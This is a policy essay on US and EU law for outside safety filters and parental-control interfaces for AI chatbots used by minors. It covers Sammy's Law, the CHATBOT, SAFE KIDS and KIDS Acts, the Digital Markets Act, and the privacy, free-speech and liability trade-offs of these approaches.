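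The maker's advertising could weaken these defences. Courts have let people sue companies for breaking their own promises. *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230* (Goldman, 2026) describes one such case, in which the Ninth Circuit allowed a suit against YOLO, an anonymous messaging app accused of making untrue statements about its safety. A company that advertises "we detect suicidal conversations" while its classifier misses a third of them therefore takes a risk that a competitor with more modest claims avoids. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive advertising, and Zuckerman and Brickman want it to oversee middleware in this way.

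If a company's human reviewer reads a suicidal message and doesn't pass it on, the family can argue that the company knew about the danger. The Ninth Circuit once allowed a claim that a website had failed to warn users about predators it had learned of from an outside source. Courts haven't settled whether the same applies to a danger that a company discovers by reading conversations. A rule that punished only companies that review conversations would discourage them from using reviewers.

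Suppose a parent asks a chatbot what to do after a toddler has swallowed some pills, and the filter removes the correct answer because it mentions an overdose. The provider is hard to blame because its answer was right. The filter's maker could invoke the filter clause, which protects tools that restrict access and doesn't require good faith. But the maker would still have to argue that someone considered the advice objectionable, which sounds strange if the filter removed it by accident.

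A filter that writes its own replacement has less legal protection. If it substituted "There's no need to worry" for an instruction to call poison control, those words would be the filter maker's own content. Silent replacement also makes the harm worse, because a parent who knew that something was missing could look for the advice elsewhere. A notice that the filter had removed an answer, with an emergency number, would be medically and legally safer.

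American filter makers can't be sure of ending such lawsuits early. In *California v. Meta*, decided in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that a company can't immediately appeal when a trial court denies it immunity under Section 230. EFF objects that companies without Meta's money will have to pay for long lawsuits that they should eventually win. A small filter maker could run out of money before a higher court considers its defence.

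In the European Union, makers of commercial filters will soon face stricter rules under the new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, so missing a harmful conversation wouldn't automatically make a filter defective, and the maker's published error rates could become important evidence. The directive exempts free, open-source software supplied outside a business, which would protect a volunteer who publishes a filter but not a company that sells one.

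## Should the law require AI providers to open an interface to outside safety tools?

A provider doesn't have to help a filter work, even if the filter is lawful. A new law could require providers to offer a delegated-access interface, a connection that lets a tool chosen by the user or a parent read or manage an account. A parental-control app could then follow a conversation without reading the screen or decrypting traffic. It could also cover the phone apps that browser extensions and most inspection proxies can't reach.

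Legislators have proposed such a requirement mainly for social media. The closest model is Sammy's Law, a bill in the US Congress named after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died of fentanyl poisoning after a drug dealer contacted him through social media and delivered the pills to his home (Knowles, *Britt pushes bipartisan Sammy’s Law to give parents new online safety tools*, 2026). The American Action Forum, a think tank, noted when discussing the 2023 version that earlier child-safety bills mostly restricted what platforms could show minors. California's legislature considered a bill on the same model in 2024 (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Let Parents Choose Protection Act of 2024*, 2024).

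### How Sammy's Law would work

The U.S. Senate's *Sammy's Law* (2026) applies to users under 17. It would work roughly like this:

1. A safety software company registers with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It has to show that no company controlled by a "covered nation", such as China or Russia, operates it, and that it will use the data only to protect children.
2. The child authorises the software. If the child is under 13, a parent does so instead.
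3. The platform lets the software manage the child's settings, contacts and posts, as the child could, but only to protect the child from harm.
4. The platform also sends the software what the child writes and receives. It can't limit these transfers to less than one an hour.
5. The software checks the material for danger and warns the parent if it finds any. It deletes everything else within five days.

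Under the Senate text, parents could switch the software on only for children under 13, although supporters present the bill as a tool for parents. Most large social networks don't admit children that young, so parents could rarely use this power. Older children would have to switch the software on themselves, though parents could make that a condition of having a phone. Chapman, who was 16, would have had to agree to it.

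The software would receive every message the child wrote or received in the past 30 days while the authorisation was in effect. It would be allowed to show the parent only what a reasonable parent needs to understand that the child faces one of 14 listed dangers, including suicide, eating disorders, drug abuse and harassment. It would not tell the parent about swearing or a new boyfriend.

The company may also share data with child-abuse authorities, with anyone who can prevent a serious and imminent threat, or in response to a court order. It may not sell the data, a ban that would have ruled out the marketing use that Urban VPN's maker disclosed in its privacy policy. But the ban covers only data obtained through the interface, so it would not apply to an extension that copied chats from the web page.

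The bill is less clear on whether the software could send messages to a second AI company for classification. Its definition of a sale exempts transfers to companies that process data on the software maker's behalf, but its list of permitted disclosures doesn't mention such companies. The bill also sets two different deadlines for deleting data after a family withdraws its permission, five days in one clause and 15 in another.

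If messages are end-to-end encrypted, the platform would have to let the family add the software as another recipient. The platform itself would still be unable to read the messages.

An independent auditor would check each software company every year. The FTC would receive the full report and publish a summary, from which the company could remove trade secrets. The FTC could suspend or permanently remove a company, though companies would usually have 45 days to fix faults found in an audit. The FTC could also use its existing powers against unfair or deceptive practices to act against platforms that didn't provide the interface.

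None of the conditions for registration covers the software's accuracy. A company has to keep its promises to customers, but it could register without measuring its false-alarm rate or miss rate. Congress could fix this by requiring companies to publish both rates from an outside test. Otherwise, parents might take registration as proof that the software works.

The bill may exclude nonprofits, because it defines a safety software provider as someone who operates "for commercial purposes". A charity that offered a free eating-disorder filter might have no right to use the interface.

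### What has happened to the bill

The House Committee on Energy and Commerce sent its version of Sammy's Law to the full House on 5 March 2026. Its *Full Committee Markup Recap* gives the vote as 36 to 16. Senators Jon Husted, Katie Britt and Mark Warner introduced the Senate version on 20 March, and Knowles reports that they were still campaigning for it in July.

By then, the House had passed a larger package without it, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House* (Bernard, 2026) doesn't list Sammy's Law among the Act's parts. The House and Senate still disagreed over the package in October, mainly about whether platforms should have a duty of care towards minors, according to Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026). Neither chamber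 appears to have passed Sammy's Law.

### Would it cover chatbots?

The Senate version covers a service only if children can use it to share text, images or video with other users they know solely through that service. ChatGPT meets the bill's threshold of 100 million monthly users, but its ordinary chats are with a model rather than another user. Its group chats probably don't change this, because the bill exempts services where strangers can meet only when someone adds them to a message.

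The law would treat a chatbot inside a social network differently. Instagram would be a covered platform, and the interface would have to include text "created by or sent to" the child through the account. On a plain reading, that includes a teenager's questions to Meta AI in Instagram and its answers. The same would apply to Grok inside X, but the separate Grok app would probably fall outside the law. A small companion app would not be covered because of its size, even if it had a social feed.

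### Bills that do cover chatbots

The American bills considered here would regulate chatbots for minors through the provider's own controls. The Senate's *CHATBOT Act* (2026), introduced in April by two Republicans and two Democrats, goes furthest in giving parents access. Children under 13 could use a chatbot only through a family account. Teenagers would need a parent's consent, and the parent could choose a family account for them too. A family account would give the parent a full record of the conversations, along with features to analyse it "at scale".

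Giving parents access to conversations would be a large change, because OpenAI currently gives them none. Teenagers would have less privacy from their parents than under Sammy's Law, where outside software reads everything but passes on only signs of danger. Such software might therefore be better for a gay teenager with hostile parents, as long as it follows the rules.

The CHATBOT Act's rules on family accounts don't require a connection for outside tools, though a parent might copy the record into one. The bill also covers only services whose primary function is to provide a chatbot, which seems to exclude Meta AI inside Instagram. If Congress passed it together with Sammy's Law, outside tools could read conversations with chatbots inside social networks, while separate chatbots would only have to offer their own controls.

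The CHATBOT Act left committee with unanimous support, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, backs it, as do the American Federation of Teachers and the AI safety group Encode AI. The committee argues that parents, not technology companies, should control how their children use chatbots. An outside interface would serve the same aim, since under the bill each company still designs the controls that parents get.

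The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a U.S. Senate bill by John Curtis and Adam Schiff, would give teenagers more privacy. Both senators also support the CHATBOT Act. Parents could set time limits, switch off features and control the chatbot's memory. They would see which chatbots the child used and for how long, but the bill doesn't entitle them to read the conversations. The provider would have to notify a linked parent if the child was at imminent risk of suicide, unless there was reason to think that telling the parent would harm the child.

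One clause in the bill could hinder an outside interface by barring the provider from sharing data from its crisis detection with third parties, except as necessary for the crisis notifications the bill requires. An outside tool that delivered those notifications might qualify for the exception, but one that combined warning signs from several chatbots might not. A law requiring such an interface would have to settle whether both kinds of tool could receive the data.

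The KIDS Act would also require a chatbot to tell minors that it isn't human, provide crisis hotline details and suggest a break after three hours. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has similar rules for companion chatbots.

| Bill | Chatbots covered | What parents or children get | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sammy's Law, Senate version | Probably only those inside large social networks | Warnings from registered software | Required |
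| CHATBOT Act, as introduced | Services that mainly provide a chatbot | Full conversation record in family accounts, with time limits and other controls | Not required |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Most general chatbots | Settings, time spent and crisis alerts | Not required; limits on sharing crisis data |
| KIDS Act, House version | Chatbots used by minors | Hotline details, disclosure and reminders to take breaks | Not required |

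### European interoperability law

The European Union's Digital Markets Act (DMA) could already require something like the interface in Sammy's Law. It applies to "gatekeepers", companies that the European Commission has designated because many people and businesses depend on their services. A gatekeeper must give users, and third parties those users authorise, continuous and real-time access to the data the users generate on a designated service.

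The EU's Digital Markets Act doesn't list chatbots as a separate category, but it does list "virtual assistants", which it defines as software that answers questions or carries out tasks and thereby provides access to other services or controls devices. A chatbot that books flights fits this definition better than one that only talks. The Commission's first designations, in September 2023, included no virtual assistant. Unless the Commission designates a chatbot, the chatbot's provider has no duty under the act to give access to its data. Even that duty wouldn't let a parent's tool hold back an answer.

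The GDPR covers every provider but offers much less. People can ask a company for the personal data they gave it and have that data sent to another company where technically feasible. Prompts should count as data the user provided, but the chatbot's answers probably don't. The company normally has a month to respond, which is far too long for an alert about self-harm.

### What an interface could offer

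A law could require much less than Sammy's Law does, or much more. The least intrusive option is to require providers to let outside apps control settings. A parent could then use one app to set bedtimes, switch off image generation and choose the strictest content level for ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI. No conversation would leave the provider. This would create a new danger, because someone who broke into the app could loosen the settings of thousands of children at once. The interface could prevent this by letting the app tighten settings by itself but requiring the parent's confirmation to loosen them.

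Risk alerts would reveal more. The provider would send the tool a category and a level, such as "self-harm, moderate", without the text. This would help most with teenagers who use several chatbots. If each provider reacts only after five worrying messages, a teenager who writes three to ChatGPT and three to Gemini triggers neither, but a tool that received the weaker signals from both could count six. Even a category alone is sensitive, though, and it could reach a hostile parent. The tool would also miss any danger that the provider doesn't detect, and ChatGPT seems to have missed dangers often in Common Sense Media's tests.

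A provider could also reserve a space beside the answer for a note from an outside safety tool. If a question concerned a medicine, for example, the provider could send the tool only that topic, and the tool could return the number of a poison helpline. A tool that fact-checked answers would also need their text. The notes would work in phone apps, keep working after redesigns and leave a signed answer intact. But the space could also carry advertisements or links to fraudulent sites, and users might think the provider had written them. The app would have to label each note with its author, and the law could limit links to an approved list.

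Read access to the text would let an outside classifier look for dangers that the provider's own classifier had missed, and would reduce the need for riskier workarounds. OpenAI's Enterprise interface already gives employers' tools this kind of access. However, a single company with this access could hold the conversations of many children, although the five-day limit in Sammy's Law would greatly reduce what a thief could find.

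Providers could reduce this risk further by sending the text only to a guard model on the parent's or child's device. A law that required transfers to the maker's servers could discourage this design, and Sammy's Law seems to be written with such transfers in mind.

A tool with read access often receives messages too late to prevent harm. With one transfer an hour, it would receive a message half an hour after it was sent, on average. This may be soon enough for a parent to notice an eating disorder, but a teenager could read and follow instructions for an overdose in that time.

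To stop a harmful answer from appearing in a phone app, the provider would have to wait for the safety tool to check the text before displaying it. SentGuard takes 36 milliseconds to check a chunk of 10 tokens. If the network adds 100 milliseconds and the chatbot writes 50 tokens a second, each check finishes before the next chunk is ready, and the whole answer arrives only 0.14 seconds late. At 320 tokens a second, the checks would add about 1.7 seconds to a 160-token answer that takes half a second to write.

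This option also creates the most serious new risks. If the tool's server failed, the chatbot would have to either run without the tool's protection or stop answering for all of the tool's customers, unless it fell back on the provider's strictest setting. A tool that could rewrite answers could also insert falsehoods, so the law could limit it to hiding text and showing a message from a fixed list. Even then, it could hide accurate medical advice or political views, and users could not easily find out why.

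Settings and alerts would be the easiest to require because they leave the conversation with the provider and use controls and classifiers that large providers already have. But they add little independent judgment, which is the main reason to want an outside filter. Letting the filter read conversations on the user's device would add that judgment, with much less loss of privacy than sending a copy to the filter maker's server.

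### Competition and provider incentives

Lawmakers might have to require an interface because providers have little reason to offer one to families. OpenAI built one for employers, who pay for expensive plans and may refuse to buy a product they can't monitor. Families with free accounts don't have that bargaining power.

Providers can answer that employers own the workspace but parents don't own their teenagers. This is a good reason to limit what parents see, but a weaker reason to deny them any choice over who checks their teenager's conversations for danger, since the provider's reviewers already read some of those conversations.

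The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likes the basic idea. In *Sammy's Law*, Cato's analysis of the House version, Gardner and Inserra (2026) argue that an interface would let outside developers and platforms compete over safety and let parents, rather than the state, decide how children use social media. They also welcome that the bill doesn't depend on broad age verification, which they consider a privacy risk.

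But Gardner and Inserra think the bill could keep new companies out of the market it is meant to create. Registration and annual audits cost about the same whether a company has many customers or few. If they came to $200,000 a year, a company with 2,000 customers would have to charge each family an extra $100 a year, while one with 200,000 customers would need only $1. Established companies such as Bark might be able to afford compliance more easily than a start-up with a better classifier. A public fund for audits would reduce the problem, and so would lighter rules for tools that control settings but never receive text.

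### Security and privacy objections

Gardner and Inserra warn that an interface also gives attackers a new target. They cite Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that misused Facebook's interface to obtain data on 87 million people, and a breach of a T-Mobile interface that exposed 37 million accounts. They also object that the House version gives platforms only 30 days to build the interface after regulators issue guidance. The Senate version gives existing platforms 180 days from enactment.

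The comparison with Cambridge Analytica only partly fits chatbots. Facebook let apps collect data about their users' friends, who had never agreed to it. A chatbot conversation usually involves only one person, so an interface would expose fewer bystanders, although teenagers do write about their friends. But the text may be far more intimate than a Facebook profile.

An interface should also be compared with what families use now. Browser extensions have already copied millions of people's AI chats, and some families install root certificates that weaken their encryption. An interface with registration, short data retention and narrow permissions would probably be safer for families that would otherwise use such tools, but it would add a risk for families that would otherwise use nothing. A mandate could therefore make things worse overall if it mainly attracted new users and the tools protected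 their data poorly.

Gardner and Inserra's sharpest criticism is that companies would make too many false reports to the police. They argue that if a company is allowed to report an imminent threat and doesn't, a family could sue it after a death, so it will report anything that might be serious. Under the threshold formula for filters, a company that fears a missed threat 99 times as much as a false report should report any threat with more than a 1% chance of being real. Teenagers' dark jokes would easily exceed that threshold. Gardner and Inserra also cite research linking police contact to later offending and arrests, although this doesn't prove that the contact caused them.

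They would allow these disclosures only to a parent or guardian, who knows the child and can tell a joke from a threat. That would prevent many false reports, but it would not protect a child who is in danger from their father. The Senate version lets the company report to the child-abuse authorities without telling the parent if telling the parent would put the child at serious risk. Under a compromise, companies could tell parents about ambiguous threats and make outside reports only for abuse and clear emergencies.

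They also fear that the government could use safety software to obtain encrypted messages, including through administrative subpoenas, which don't need a judge's approval. The Senate version allows disclosure under a court order or a subpoena from a judge or grand jury, but it also allows any disclosure that another law requires, so an administrative subpoena might still succeed. The surest protection is to run the classifier on the device, so that the software's maker has nothing to hand over.

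### Would enough families use it?

Fukuyama doubted that enough consumers would pay for middleware, and the low use of Snapchat's free parental controls supports this doubt. In January 2024, Snap's chief executive told a Senate committee that about 400,000 of the app's roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States, or 2%, had linked their account to a parent's.

If harm is spread evenly among teenagers, a tool that reaches a share u of them and prevents a share e of the harm they would otherwise suffer reduces total harm by u × e. A tool that reaches 2% of teenagers and prevents half of the harm to them reduces the total by 1%. A change by the provider that prevented only 5% of the harm, but for all teenagers, would prevent five times as much.

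Harm isn't spread evenly, though. Parents may be more likely to install a tool after a teenager's suicide attempt or eating disorder. If the 2% who used it accounted for a fifth of all harm, the same tool would reduce the total by 10%. But it could also miss the teenagers in the most danger, whose parents may be absent, overwhelmed or part of the problem. Research on who installs these tools would be more useful here than another benchmark for guard models.

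Low use weakens the case for requiring an expensive interface but doesn't settle it. Large providers already run interfaces for developers and employers, and Gardner and Inserra expect similar experience at social media companies to reduce setup costs there. Maintenance and security would still be ongoing expenses. Exempting small providers would spare them these costs, but it could also exempt companion apps with weaker protections than ChatGPT's.

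### Free speech

An American court would probably judge a law requiring an interface by what it forces the provider to do. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) explains that courts apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, to many rules that single out speech by its content. Content-neutral rules usually face a more lenient test, and some rules on product design don't restrict speech at all. The report analyzes the KIDS Act, but the same tests would apply to an interface requirement.

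Requiring providers to let parents set a bedtime looks like a rule on product design. Requiring them to display an outside company's note beside an answer is harder to defend, because it makes them carry someone else's words. Requiring them to withhold an answer whenever an outside tool flags it could raise the same problem, though the parent would choose the tool and the government wouldn't choose the content. Courts also have not settled how far a chatbot's answers count as protected speech. In May 2025, the trial judge in the Character.AI case declined to treat them as protected speech at that stage.

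Because teenagers have free-speech rights, an optional interface that lets parents choose a filter seems easier to defend than compulsory parental consent. The interface leaves the decision within the family, whereas the CHATBOT Act would forbid a teenager to open an account without a parent's consent. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), which struck down California's limits on selling violent video games to minors, the Supreme Court doubted that the state could generally make minors' access to speech depend on their parents' consent.

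The government could still influence what the tools block. Gardner and Inserra warn that the FTC, which would decide who may register, could press companies to watch for particular political views. The Senate version gives companies a right to appeal, but a company that depends on registration may prefer to comply. Fixed technical criteria for registration would leave the FTC less room to apply such pressure.

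### Would providers do less?

Once parents can choose an outside tool, a provider might blame them for not using it, or blame the tool's maker when something goes wrong. Sammy's Law protects platforms from damages arising from data transfers if they comply with the law in good faith. The law doesn't excuse a dangerous product, but a company could still argue in court that the family turned down an available protection.

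Under the SAFE KIDS Act, a parent's decision to use, change or switch off one of the Act's parental settings would generally not be a defence for the provider. This is a good rule, and an interface law could apply it to outside tools too. A provider whose chatbot encouraged self-harm would then remain responsible whether or not the family had installed a filter.

### A duty of care instead

Congress could instead require providers to make their products safer for everyone. The Senate's Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent certain harms to minors when designing features. The House replaced this duty of care with a requirement for "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms. Bernard notes that the House list leaves out several mental-health harms in the Senate's text. Senators Blackburn and Blumenthal,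 who wrote KOSA, argue in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) that without the duty of care, technology companies will go on profiting from children and leave parents to deal with the results.

The SAFE KIDS Act would impose something similar on chatbots. Before offering a chatbot to children, a provider would have to assess the risks and take reasonable measures against them. An outside auditor would test the chatbot every year with artificial accounts, so nobody would have to read real children's conversations. A provider that failed to maintain a safeguard could have to pay $1,000 per affected user, or $1 billion if the failure affected a million teenagers.

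Unlike an interface, this approach protects children whose parents do nothing and gives no new company access to private text. It also lets the provider use information that outsiders lack. The audits would supply some of the independence that middleware is meant to provide, although they check samples rather than each teenager's conversations as they happen.

However, the audit rules need revision. The provider has to pay for the audit, but the rules disqualify any auditor who has received money from a chatbot provider in the previous three years or accepts any during the audit. Taken literally, these rules make a normal paid audit impossible, so the money might have to go through the FTC or an independent fund.

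A duty of care also discourages speech, because a provider that could be punished for harmful answers but not for excessive refusals has reason to block honest questions about drugs, sex or depression. Roll Call reports that KOSA has met strong opposition from free-speech advocates and the technology industry, and that Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass it by unanimous consent shortly before the autumn recess. A duty of care also sets one standard for everyone, while an interface lets a family with a child recovering from anorexia choose stricter rules than other families.

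The Reason Foundation's *The Senate’s CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* objects that the CHATBOT Act would write one product design into law as if it suited every chatbot. An interface law could have the same problem if it specified the technical format. Lawmakers could avoid this by listing what families must be able to do and leaving the format to a standards body that includes both providers and filter makers.

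### Controls in the operating system

Operating system makers could also help, without a new interface from chatbot providers. Apple, Google and Microsoft already let parents block apps and limit screen time. The House committee approved the App Store Accountability Act, 26 votes to 23, on the same day as Sammy's Law. Another bill would require app stores to send apps "age signals" and let parents stop their children from downloading an app. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, has proposed a voluntary version in which a parent marks the child's device, and any app with age-restricted content has to check for the mark.

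In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, ChatGPT never switched a teenager's adult account to the teen version. An age signal from the phone could trigger that switch without anyone having to read the conversation. But the signal wouldn't alert a parent that the child had stopped eating, and a teenager could avoid it by using a friend's computer.

An operating system could also give safety tools controlled access to the text on the screen. A parent would pick a guard model, and the system would run it in a sandbox with no internet connection. The model could cover a harmful answer or send the parent a short alert, but it couldn't upload the conversation. This would work for every chatbot app on the device, including small companion apps that a law on providers might exempt. It would give parents most of the benefits of read access without putting a copy of the conversation on another server.

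It would also give a few companies even more power. Google makes both Android and Gemini, and Microsoft makes both Windows and Copilot, so each would control the tools that check its own chatbot. In Europe, the DMA requires companies with designated operating systems to give outside developers the same features that their own services use. A filter maker can therefore demand equal treatment, but can't use that rule to make Apple or Google build a feature that neither of them uses.
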